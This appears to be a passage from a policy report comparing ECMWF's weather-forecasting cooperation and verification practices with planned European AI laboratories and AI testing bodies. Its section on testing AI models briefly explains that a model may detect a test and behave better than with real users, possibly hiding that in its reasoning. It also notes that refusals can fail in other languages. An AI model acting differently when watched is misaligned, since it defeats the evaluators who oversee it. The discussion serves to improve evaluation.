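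DeepMind trained the model on global weather data and records of almost 5,000 historical storms, then tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. AIFS learned from ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses, which on average understate how strong storms are. The storm records may therefore explain part of DeepMind's lead, though its researchers say they do not fully understand why the model predicts strength so well on a 28 km grid.

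The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model's forecasts of storm tracks were better than the Center's official ones in the 2026 season up to 6 September, by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the Center's. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who co-wrote DeepMind's paper. That is a reason for some caution, but other experts can check the figures against the storms' recorded paths.

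Hurricane Isaias followed in October. Conventional models first predicted that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. But the Center's forecasters, who blend several models, did better on the storm's strength, according to its director, Michael Brennan (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

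Franklin's 2026 figures include neither of ECMWF's models, so they do not show how far behind ECMWF is. In 2025 its AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's but was "absolutely atrocious" on strength, in Lowry's words. Its strength forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past averages. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error in strength to a third when applied to the 2025 storms. The correction does not yet cover the ensemble, which forecasters find more useful.

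ECMWF is doing better at longer ranges. Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that its experimental model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead matches its physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth. The model also predicts one part of a major pattern of tropical rainfall about eight days further ahead. ECMWF has published this model's parameters, as DeepMind has for WeatherNext Cyclones.

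### Was ECMWF overtaken, or did it catch up?

One reading is that the consortium spent decades and a great deal of public money on the data, and private companies then used that data to beat it. The dates support this. ECMWF released its first experimental model only after the companies had shown that the method worked, and the design drew on GraphCast and a 2022 model by Ryan Keisler. The best-known AI weather model today is Google's.

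On the other reading, ECMWF recovered quickly. It had an AI model in daily service about two years after the companies' breakthroughs, and an ensemble four months later. Its earlier physics-based improvements had added about a day of useful forecast per decade. It could move fast because it already had the training data, the daily analyses, staff who knew how to find a forecast's faults, and weather services in 35 countries ready to use the result. It also needed only about £2 million a year in new money.

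Both readings are accurate but incomplete, and the second overstates the role of pooling. The first AIFS appeared before the joint project with national services began, so that collaboration can't explain the initial recovery. It does help explain how AI forecasting then spread to Germany, Norway and other countries. Catching up was also fairly easy. Keisler had built a global model without a large team, and many universities could run 64 GPUs for a week.

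Openness helped ECMWF at least as much as pooling did. The companies used its data but published their methods, which ECMWF then used. Lang and Magnusson report that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind later adopted ECMWF's approach to training ensembles. Lang and colleagues found that AIFS differed much less from GraphCast than from the physics-based model, and they attributed this partly to the training data that AIFS and GraphCast share.

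Being overtaken also did ECMWF little harm. Its purpose is to give its members good forecasts, and they can use Google's published model as well as their own. Relying on a company is still risky, because it could stop publishing its models or start charging for them. Skålin, Kristiansen and colleagues argue in *What would it take?* that weather services need open models, training data and software to avoid being locked in. If Google changes its policy, ECMWF's members will still have AIFS, which is a good alternative even if it is not always the best model.

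### How far this applies to general-purpose AI

A joint AI laboratory could reasonably expect to repeat ECMWF's success with other narrow models. The best candidates are subjects such as floods, crop yields or electricity demand, where governments already hold large, consistent datasets and can check predictions against what happened. The laboratory's members would have data that companies lacked, and a modest budget might be enough.

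One difference is that general-purpose models cost much more to train than weather models like AIFS. AIFS ENS has only 229 million parameters, and the 90-day training run on 10,000 GPUs discussed earlier would take about 2,000 times as many GPU-hours as the early AIFS did. A laboratory could afford to repeat a failed AIFS run many times, but a single failed run at the larger scale could use up a year's budget.

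No group of governments has a dataset like ERA5 for general-purpose AI either. Developers train these models on text, code, images and people's judgements of the models' answers. Much of the text, code and images belongs to other people and organisations, and the companies have collected the judgements themselves. The leading companies also keep many of their training methods secret, so a public laboratory could not copy them as ECMWF copied Google's published design.

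ECMWF also knew exactly what it was trying to match, and its scientists could choose the weights in their error formula without much controversy. A general-purpose model might write better software than a rival but give worse medical advice, and twenty-three governments would find it hard to agree on how much weight to give each ability.

Finally, weather forecasting has a natural limit, because the atmosphere is chaotic and most of the information in its starting state is lost after about two weeks. As the leaders approach that limit, their progress should slow, allowing others to catch up. Nobody has found a similar limit for general-purpose AI. The leading companies also use their models to help build the next ones, so a laboratory that needed two years to match today's best model would probably still be well behind when it finished.

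Governments could share AI tools as ECMWF's members share Anemoi, without building a frontier model. They could jointly maintain training datasets in their own languages, along with software for adapting and testing open-weight models, while each country built what it needed. A joint evaluation body could use this software to run outside models side by side, as ECMWF did with GraphCast, provided the developers published the parameters or gave the body access.

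## Common scoring of forecasts and its use for testing AI models

ECMWF could compare AIFS with Google's and Huawei's models because weather centres had agreed long before on how to score a forecast. Without an agreement, two centres could each correctly claim the best forecast, one for wind over Asia and the other for temperature over Europe. WMO (2023) sets the rules in a manual for centres that produce global forecasts. The table gives the main rules for scoring forecasts of conditions above the ground.

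| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Variables | Wind, temperature and pressure patterns at several heights, and pressure at sea level |
| Range | Every 24 hours, up to ten days ahead |
| Areas | Nine, including the tropics, both polar regions, and Europe with North Africa |
| Grid | Points 1.5 degrees apart, about 167 km at the equator |
| Reference data | The centre's own analysis and a common list of weather-balloon stations |
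| Long-term averages | One dataset for all centres |
| Delivery | Every month |

WMO chose a coarse grid partly so that centres could compare today's models with much older ones, but the grid hides most of the fine detail that a 9 km model adds.

The two kinds of reference data have different weaknesses. A centre's analysis covers the whole globe, but it comes partly from the centre's own model. If that model is always too warm over the Sahara, where there are few measurements, the analysis may be too warm as well, and the score will then understate the error. Weather balloons give an independent check, but there are few of them over the oceans.

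### One score on four temperatures

The most familiar score is the root-mean-square error. WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012) defines it as

RMSE = √( Σ wᵢ (forecastᵢ − actualᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ )

where wᵢ is the weight of place *i*. Weather stations all count equally. On a grid, the weight is the cosine of the latitude, because grid points crowd together towards the poles. A point at 60° north therefore counts half as much as one on the equator.

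Suppose two centres forecast the temperature in four cities, in degrees Celsius:

| City | Actual | Centre A | Error | Centre B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 17 | 18 | +1 | 19 | +2 |
| Paris | 14 | 12 | −2 | 12 | −2 |
| Berlin | 9 | 9 | 0 | 11 | +2 |
| Helsinki | 2 | 6 | +4 | 0 | −2 |

Centre A's squared errors are 1, 4, 0 and 16. Their average is 5.25, and the square root of that gives an RMSE of 2.29 degrees. Centre B's squared errors are all 4, so its RMSE is 2 degrees and B wins. If the judges instead average the errors while ignoring their signs, A wins with 1.75 degrees to B's 2. Squaring gives extra weight to A's one large error, in Helsinki. For temperatures near the ground, WMO requires centres to report both measures, so neither centre could publish only the measure on which it did better.

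Four cities on one day are far too few to rank forecasting centres. Even with a month of results, a small lead may be luck. WMO's manual therefore suggests drawing days at random from the record, in blocks of three, and recalculating the score many times to see how much it varies. It uses blocks because a centre that misjudges a storm on Monday will often misjudge it on Tuesday too.

### Collecting rivals' scores

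WMO chose ECMWF in 2011 to collect the scores of single forecasts, according to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*. The Japan Meteorological Agency does the same for ensemble forecasts. ECMWF keeps an archive, publishes comparisons, supplies the long-term averages and contacts a centre if its scores are missing or look wrong. Once a year the centres report any changes to their models and to how they calculate scores.

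Each centre calculates its own scores, so this system depends on trust. For wave forecasts, however, centres send their forecasts to ECMWF, which calculates the scores. ECMWF can later add a new score or new measurements without asking the centres to redo their calculations.

ECMWF competes with the centres whose results it collects, and its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its lead over other global centres grew. Rivals have little reason to suspect the figures, since they can obtain ECMWF's forecasts and compare them with the same balloon measurements. ECMWF also set its main measures in advance, in its strategy for 2016 to 2025, so it could not easily switch to a more favourable one after a bad year. According to ECMWF, one of these measures is how many days ahead its forecast of pressure patterns stays above a fixed standard.

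### The AI Weather Quest

In August 2025 ECMWF opened a contest for AI weather forecasts three and four weeks ahead, a range at which even good forecasts are only slightly better than guessing. ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) let almost any adult with experience in AI take part, alone or in a team of up to ten. There is no prize money. Each week, entrants have four days to upload forecasts made using only data available on the start date. The forecasts cover days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32, so the first of those days is still about two weeks away when the upload period ends.

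Teams forecast temperature, rainfall and pressure as probabilities. For each place and time of year, past weather falls into five equally common classes, such as coldest to warmest. Somebody with no other information would give each class 20%, a forecast that meteorologists call climatology. The contest measures how much better a team does:

skill = 1 − (team's error / climatology's error)

Suppose a team gives the five temperature classes 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40%, and the week falls in the warmest class. The error is calculated from running totals, which are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 for the team and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the actual outcome. The squared differences add up to an error of 0.57. Climatology's error is 1.20, so the team's skill is about 0.53. If the week had fallen in the coldest class, the team's error would have been 1.97 and its skill −0.64, so being confident and wrong can lower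 a team's score a lot.

More than 45 teams from over 20 countries entered in the first year, according to ECMWF (2026). *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) describes the first six months. A Microsoft-led team called MicroEnsemble won both three-month periods. It used AI to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts rather than forecasting from scratch, and the corrected forecasts were significantly better than the originals on all three variables at both ranges. The best AI-only model was a version of ECMWF's AIFS, which clearly improved on the physics-based forecasts only for rainfall.

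The contest also drew good ideas that needed little code or computing power. A team from a regional climate centre in China came second for forecasts three weeks ahead in the winter period. ECMWF (2026) reported that the team's rainfall method took fewer than 100 lines of extra code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer. Three other teams scored highest in spring 2026, with one from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University in first place (ECMWF's *Awards Webinars*).

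Five teams beat climatology at both ranges in the autumn and seven in the winter. Talib and colleagues thought this suggested that teams were improving their models. At a meeting of the contest's advisory board in August 2026, a member asked whether the rise might be due to newcomers instead. ECMWF checked and found that newcomers largely explained it, according to its *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026). The number of established models that beat climatology had stayed fairly stable.

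ECMWF runs this contest, calculates the scores and enters a team of its own, which came third and fourth in the winter. It also produces ERA5T, the early version of ERA5 used as the record of the actual weather. The winning team depended on ECMWF for the forecasts it corrected, and said it had to work at weekends because they arrived late. The advisory board comes from outside ECMWF, but it is not wholly independent either, because one member, Nishadh Kalladath, also competes as part of the Kenyan team Fahamu.

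There is no sign that any of this distorted the results, and outsiders can check them because ECMWF publishes its scoring programs and the teams' forecasts. Since November 2026 it has released the forecasts on the fifth day, well before anyone knows the outcome. Checking takes some work, though, as some teams reported difficulty reproducing the official reference data.

### The network of AI institutes

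Governments have a much looser arrangement for testing AI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (UK AI Security Institute, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

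In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) score international AI bodies out of five for how formally they are organised, for example whether they have their own budget and voting rules. The network gets three points, while ECMWF would get all five.

The network's first three joint exercises covered different subjects:

| Date | Subject | Participants |
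|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A trial of joint testing | Network members |
| February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK |
| July 2025 | AI agents, which plan and use tools by themselves | Nine members, including the European Commission |

In the first exercise, each member recorded how it ran the tests, and the members compared how their methods affected the results. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and fixed faults in the code together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes drew lessons about testing methods, not about whether the model was safe.

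Small differences in method can greatly change a result. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. Another that allows ten, and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, will report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, provided the attempts are independent. Both measurements are correct, but governments that saw only the percentages might think they came from different models.

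The second exercise added the problem of language, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and an institute needs fluent speakers to judge the answer. For agents, testers must also agree on which tools the model may use and how long it may work. The UK AI Security Institute said the third exercise aimed to develop common practice for such tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

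In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued a guide to best practice for automated testing of language models. It is AI's closest equivalent to WMO's manual. But WMO also makes a set of scores compulsory and fixes a monthly date for sending them, and a guide to good practice does neither.

The new French-led centre for AI in defence is unlikely to fill the gap. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden announced in November 2026 that they intended to join, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). The centre will be in Rennes and wants NATO recognition (Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partner nations* (2026)). France's defence ministry wants it to share best practice, speed up the military use of AI and be fully operational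 during 2027. The announcement does not mention testing models. The partners have yet to draft the founding texts, so they could still add testing, but a military centre would probably keep most of its results secret.

### What AI testers could borrow

A joint evaluation body could adopt several of the weather centres' practices almost unchanged, starting with a common protocol that fixes the wording of each task, the number of attempts, the tools and the computing allowance. Members could run extra tests of their own, as weather centres do, but every report would include the common tests. When the body changed a test, it would run the old and new versions side by side for a while to keep results comparable.

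Shared equipment would help small members such as Estonia most, because they would not have to build their own. The body could maintain one testing platform and one set of isolated computers on which a model can attack dummy networks without harming anyone.

Members should also send the body full records of what a model did, not only a score, just as centres send ECMWF their wave forecasts. If testers later found that a scoring program had missed some successful attacks, they could rescore the old records. The records would need tight security, because some would contain working attacks.

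WMO's method for estimating how much chance affects results would also work for AI tests. A hundred attempts at each of ten tasks give 1,000 results but cover only ten tasks. Testers should therefore resample whole tasks, as weather centres resample blocks of days. Otherwise they will overestimate how certain their results are.

Publishing methods is harder in AI than in weather forecasting. ECMWF can release everything, since knowing the scoring program doesn't help anyone predict next month's rain. An AI evaluation body could publish its protocol, its marking rules and a few sample tasks, but it would have to keep most tasks secret. Other scientists could then criticise the method but not repeat the test. A second institute with access to the secret tasks could repeat part of it for them.

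Secondment would spread skills that are hard to write down, such as how to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model. But a tester might later join an AI company and take knowledge of the secret tasks with them. The body could limit this risk by showing each person only some of the tasks and replacing the tasks regularly.

### Tests without a right answer

Every weather forecast can be checked against the weather that follows. WMO's rules cover forecasts that start at midnight and at noon, so a centre that runs both gets about 730 results a year for each range. Dangerous abilities in AI models can't be checked so directly. Testers can't let a novice try to make a pathogen with a model's help, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or harmless experiments that need similar skills. How well these substitutes predict the real danger is a matter of judgement.

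A failed test of an AI model is also hard to interpret. If a forecast is four degrees too warm, the forecasting system was wrong. If a model breaks into a computer, the test proves that it can do so. But if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

Incentives also differ. Teams in the AI Weather Quest want high scores, so ECMWF can let them run their own models and send in the results. A company whose model is tested for dangerous abilities would usually prefer a low score. It could run the test honestly but without much effort, and an outsider who saw only the result could not tell how hard it had tried. Evaluators therefore need to run such tests themselves.

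Test questions can also leak into the data that developers use to train a model. Suppose 60 of a test's 200 tasks have leaked, and the model solves 95% of those and 40% of the 140 it hasn't seen. It solves 57 + 56 = 113 tasks and scores 56.5%, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. A leak can also make a model look less dangerous than it is if the developer trains it to refuse the leaked tasks, since it might still help with similar ones.

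The AI Weather Quest avoids leaks entirely, because the answers do not exist when teams submit their forecasts. AI testers could imitate this for some abilities by collecting security holes that engineers have just discovered and asking a model to find them before the details become public. This would give testers fresh tasks with known answers every month. This approach would not work for pathogens, where producing a known answer could be dangerous.

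A general-purpose model may also detect that it is being tested, perhaps from artificial wording or a company network with no real employees, and behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. A weather model such as AIFS makes the same forecast whether or not anyone scores it. Testers can make their tasks more realistic and check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test. But a model can detect a test without writing that down, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than a good forecast score.

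### Who decides what testers see

National weather services send their scores to ECMWF and Japan because they have agreed to and because they benefit. WMO monitors whether they comply, but a centre that stopped sending scores would mainly lose a free comparison with its rivals. An AI company gains less from outside testing and risks more, including the exposure of trade secrets and a delayed launch.

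Unless a government intervenes, the company also decides what kind of access to give:

- Testers who get only the public version, with its safeguards on, learn whether the safeguards work. They may not learn what the model could do if a criminal got round them.
- A version without safeguards shows the model's abilities more clearly.
- The model's written reasoning helps testers to see why it failed or whether it recognised the test.
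- Permission to train the model further lets them check whether a little extra training would bring out a hidden ability.

Testers also need enough time. Three days of access before release may be enough for automated questions but not for a careful study of agents. Open-weight models cause none of these difficulties, but testers get them only after release, when they can no longer be withheld.

European law has begun to change this. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can demand access, including to source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A joint evaluation body appointed in this role would have legal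 power behind its requests, which the network of institutes lacks. But Article 92 does not guarantee access before a model's release. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it might not let the body share detailed results with members outside the EU, such as Britain.

The American arrangement is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework for companies to give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. In October, the legal affairs site Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). American companies therefore have a strong reason to co-operate with their government's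 testers.

None of this gives a European body any access. The US government could object to a company showing an unreleased model to foreign testers. The United States, where most leading developers are based, is not on the published lists of participants in the network's second and third exercises. A European body would need its own agreements with the companies, and its best argument would be the size of its members' markets. Governments could, for instance, buy AI services only from companies that had given the body at least a month to test each new model.

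### Building and testing in one organisation

ECMWF makes forecasts and also scores those of rival centres, so a European consortium might want to build and test AI models in one organisation too. This would save money, since engineers who train models are often good at finding their faults. ECMWF benefits in a similar way, because collecting other centres' wave forecasts lets it spot weaknesses in its own immediately.

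For AI, that benefit would give companies a reason to refuse access to their models. A weather centre gives away little when it sends ECMWF a forecast, and entrants in the AI Weather Quest keep their models. A company that handed an unreleased model to a joint laboratory would be showing it to a competitor, and could not be sure that the testers would keep its secrets.

The laboratory would also have to test its own models, and outsiders could not repeat the scoring as they can with forecasts, because the tasks would be secret. Rivals would suspect favouritism if the laboratory's model did well, and its director would have a reason to question the test if the model did badly. Putting development and testing in separate departments would help a little, but they would still share a director and a budget. Two organisations with different directors, staff and funding would be safer, with the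 evaluation body testing the laboratory's models on the same terms as everyone else's. The same governments might still pay for both, so an institute from a country outside the consortium should repeat some of the tests on the laboratory's models.

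## How planned joint AI laboratories compare

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint AI laboratory in Paris called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). They are setting it up with the European Commission. Companies have promised most of the money announced for EFAI so far, whereas public money covers most of ECMWF's costs, including its computer. Governments plan to give EFAI time on public computers.

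### What the seven countries announced

According to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), EFAI will be an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing and engineering for a university. Its founders want it to keep researchers in Europe and lead to new companies. They describe its work under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", so they seem more interested in finding the next kind of AI than in copying today's chatbots.

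In February the project apparently had another name, the European Frontier AI initiative. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that its early priorities included agents, AI for robots and other machines, and world models, which predict how their surroundings will change. Research like this often fails, so EFAI's members could pay for several years and get only papers and a few start-ups, whereas ECMWF's members get a forecast every day.

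The founders say EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German IT company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. If the €1 billion includes this sum, companies are providing up to four-fifths of it. A day after the launch, eight large European companies promised to work together on AI projects, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* in Hürriyet Daily News. That pledge came out of the same Paris meetings but seems to be separate from EFAI's budget.

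The participating countries are also "planning" to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running constantly, slightly more than the 10,000-GPU cluster imagined earlier. It would be enough for four 90-day training runs on such a cluster each year. At €2 per GPU-hour, the computing would be worth €200 million a year, more than the private money.

EFAI could do much less with these hours if they were split among machines in different countries. An equal split among seven countries would give it about 1,630 GPUs in each. A run that takes 90 days on 10,000 GPUs would take about a year and a half on one country's share. Split hours would still suit a laboratory that runs many medium-sized experiments, which is probably what EFAI will be at first. To train one large model, it would need some countries to give it most of a machine for months, and universities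 and companies in those countries would have to wait.

### Legal form, openness and what is still undecided

The founders want EFAI to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form the EU created in 2022 for projects shared by at least three of its member states. The Commission sets up an EDIC by adopting a decision, so the members don't need to ratify a treaty as ECMWF's members did. The Commission has promised to speed up approvals.

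Under the 2022 rules, states must together hold most of the votes in an EDIC's assembly, however much companies contribute. Schwarz Digits and AMD therefore could not outvote the governments, although they could threaten to stop paying. The Commission can veto decisions about work that its own programmes help to fund, but it has no veto in ECMWF's Council.

An EDIC must obey EU law and the law of the country where it has its seat, and it lacks ECMWF's immunity from courts and inspectors. The EU's AI Act would therefore apply to EFAI much as it does to a company, with the same exemptions for research. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 400 trillion useful operations a second on each GPU, EFAI could pass that threshold using about 7% of its computing for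 one year. If it released the model, it would have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

EFAI's founders say its work will be based on "open science", which usually means publishing papers, and often code and data. This does not settle whether EFAI would publish the parameters of a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The members could keep their promise by publishing the methods and deciding for each model whether to publish its parameters, but they would find it easier to agree on this before they have such a model.

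At or shortly before the launch, the EDIC still needed approval and the computing was planned but not committed. In February, Bertuzzi reported that the laboratory had no location or leader. EFAI has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

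The project is already late. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, gave the first quarter of 2026 as the launch date for what appears to be the same project. It launched at least eight months later. That is still quick compared with the nearly twelve years ECMWF took to produce its first daily forecast.

### EFAI under ECMWF's voting rules

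If EFAI's members copied ECMWF's rules, Germany could block every budget by itself. A budget would need the support of at least two-thirds of the members, and those members would have to provide at least two-thirds of the contributions. The table estimates each country's share of contributions from its gross domestic product in 2024, which is close enough to national income for this purpose.

| States voting against | Their share of contributions | Outcome |
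|---|---|---|
| Germany | 37% | Blocked |
| France | 25% | Passes |
| Italy and the Netherlands | 28% | Passes |
| France and Italy | 43% | Blocked |
| Poland, Finland and Luxembourg | 10% | Blocked |

No ECMWF member has such a veto. Applying EUMETSAT's 30% limit on a state's voting weight would remove the veto, but Germany might then ask why it should pay 37%.

ECMWF's one-fifth rule on dissolution would be even less suitable, because any one of Germany, France or Italy could trigger it by leaving. The remaining countries' bills would rise by about 58% if Germany left, 33% if France did and 23% if Italy did.

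EFAI could avoid some of this by not charging according to income. Its members plan to contribute computing, and a small country with a large public supercomputer could provide more than the size of its economy suggests. Unlike ECMWF's members, who all pay in money, EFAI's members would then have to agree on what each contribution was worth, since an hour on a new GPU can be worth several hours on an old one.

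### A laboratory thirty times the size

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has proposed a much larger laboratory, called "CERN for AI". CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is €10–12 billion a year, or roughly 150 times what states contribute to ECMWF.

CFG would set up the laboratory as a joint undertaking, an organisation the EU creates under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EuroHPC, which is buying the LUMI-AI supercomputer, is a joint undertaking. EU governments can approve one by a qualified majority, so no single country could block it. CFG bases its choice on a legal analysis it commissioned from The Good Lobby, a non-profit, and argues that a joint undertaking could be accountable to the public and still act as flexibly as a start-up.

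The EU, the member countries and private partners would provide most of the money. If the member countries paid the full cost, split according to CERN's contribution scale, Germany would pay €2.0–2.4 billion a year and Estonia almost €20 million. They would actually pay less because the EU and companies would share the cost, and CFG also expects income from licensing technology and renting out computing.

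That expected income gives some idea of who would own the results and who could use them. A laboratory can sell licences only for technology it has rights to, so it would have to restrict free use of some of its work, as ECMWF did for decades before it opened its forecasts. Renting out computing is harder to combine with the laboratory's main purpose, because a large training run can occupy the whole machine. The laboratory would have spare computing mostly between runs, when customers might not need it.

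CFG wants decisions to be faster than in earlier European projects. In its commentary on the Frontier AI initiative, it recommends a board with both technical and political members and advises against relying on consensus. It also suggests mixed-nationality teams and would welcome Canadian, Swiss and British partners.

CFG and EFAI's founders differ most on secrecy. CFG wants the new laboratory to do research that is best done in-house because it is sensitive or has military as well as civilian uses. It warns that successful research would attract spies and thieves. EFAI's founders emphasise openness. A laboratory could publish some projects and protect others, but it would need to separate the staff and computers for the two kinds of project from the start. Researchers who joined to publish might not want to work on the protected projects.

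### Middle-sized states, with or without the United States

Two other proposals would bring in countries outside Europe. In November 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford, the Montreal AI institute Mila and other institutions published a blueprint for countries to develop advanced AI together. A proposal from July 2025 would have the United States lead a partnership of allies.

Voting would depend heavily on whether the United States took part. Suppose the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) set up a laboratory and shared the cost by national income. The United States would pay roughly 60%. Under ECMWF's rules it could block any budget, and if it left, the others' bills would rise to about two and a half times their previous level, so in practice the other members would have to accept most of its conditions.

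Without the United States, Germany would be the largest payer with less than a quarter of the total, so no country's contribution would be large enough to give it a veto. The balance of contributions would be much closer to ECMWF's. But the group would have less than half the income to draw on, and would still depend on American companies for most of its chips.

An American-led laboratory would have better access to chips and experienced staff. But the United States already has most of the leading AI companies, so its government would need a reason to share a publicly funded model. It might let allies use the model on American machines without giving them a copy, but that would give members little protection against being cut off. A EUMETSAT-style limit on voting weight would give the allies more influence, but Congress would be unlikely to pay 60% of the cost for 30% of the votes.

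The table sets the two European designs beside ECMWF.

| | ECMWF | EFAI | CFG's "CERN for AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Global weather forecasts | Long-term AI research | Advanced AI built in Europe |
| Members | 23 Member States | Seven founding states, with the Commission | The EU, member countries and companies |
| Legal form | Its own treaty | EDIC, awaiting approval | Joint undertaking |
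| Voting | One vote per state; budgets also need two-thirds of contributions | States must hold most votes | CFG advises against consensus |
| Money | £189.2 million revenue in 2024 | More than €1 billion to start | €30–35 billion over three years |
| Computing | One leased supercomputer | 100 million GPU-hours a year, planned | Its own, partly for rent |
| Access to results | Open data, with paid delivery | "Open science" | Some technology under licence |

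### What the Commission calls a CERN for AI

Supporters of a single large laboratory complain that the European Commission uses the name "CERN for AI" for much smaller schemes. In Paris in February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen applied it to a planned €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories (very large data centres). She called the partnership behind them "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris Action Summit*.

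The gigafactories are large enough, but each provides computing to many separate users who keep their own results, whereas CERN's members run one laboratory together and share what it discovers. By July 2026 the EU was inviting bids for seven gigafactories, with just under €10 billion in subsidies (Rhein-Zeitung, *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories*, 2026). The bidders include Schwarz Digits, one of EFAI's main funders, which may soon have computing of its own to sell to laboratories.

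The complaint about size fits RAISE better. In her July 2024 programme, von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) repeats the promise without the comparison to CERN. The promise led to RAISE, a virtual institute with €107 million that operates as a network of existing centres, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. That is about one three-hundredth of the sum CFG wants. In November 2026 a group with centres in 17 countries won the competition to run the pilot (Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026)).

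A network of institutes like RAISE can be useful, as the weather services' joint machine-learning project is, but it cannot train a very large model without a very large computer. Calling such a network a CERN for AI may lead ministers to think they have already funded such a laboratory.

### Can governments afford the frontier?

Supporters of a joint laboratory have a good case that it is affordable. The seven EFAI countries have a combined annual output of almost €12 trillion, so even €12 billion a year would be only about 0.1% of it. Governments spend more than that on many things that voters hardly notice, but they may not want to spend it on AI. In November 2026, 54 company founders and scientists, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, called for a radical increase in AI investment in the next EU budget, which will run from 2028 to 2034 (Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy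 i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026)).

Cost estimates vary widely, partly because people want to buy different things. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-invented the design behind most current language models, said in June 2026 that building a European AI would take €50 billion, mainly for quickly available data centres (*KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026)).

| Scheme or estimate | Sum | What it would pay for |
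|---|---|---|
| RAISE | €107 million | A network of research centres |
| EFAI | More than €1 billion, plus computing | One research laboratory |
| Gigafactories | Almost €10 billion in subsidies | Seven large data centres |
| CFG's "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion over three years | A laboratory with its own computing |
| Uszkoreit's estimate | €50 billion | A European AI and fast access to data centres |

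CFG argues that governments must hurry because the cost of developing a leading model multiplies by 3.5 each year. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one. If such a model costs $1 billion in 2027 and the growth continues, it will cost about $12 billion in 2029 and $150 billion in 2031. EFAI's private money averages €160 million a year. Even with the planned computing, its resources would be worth about €360 million a year, well below the 2027 threshold.

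This argument can also count against a joint laboratory. If costs really grew 3.5 times a year, €35 billion would buy a place at the frontier for only a few years. The members would then have to pay far more or fall behind, and no voting rule will make finance ministries triple an already large contribution every year.

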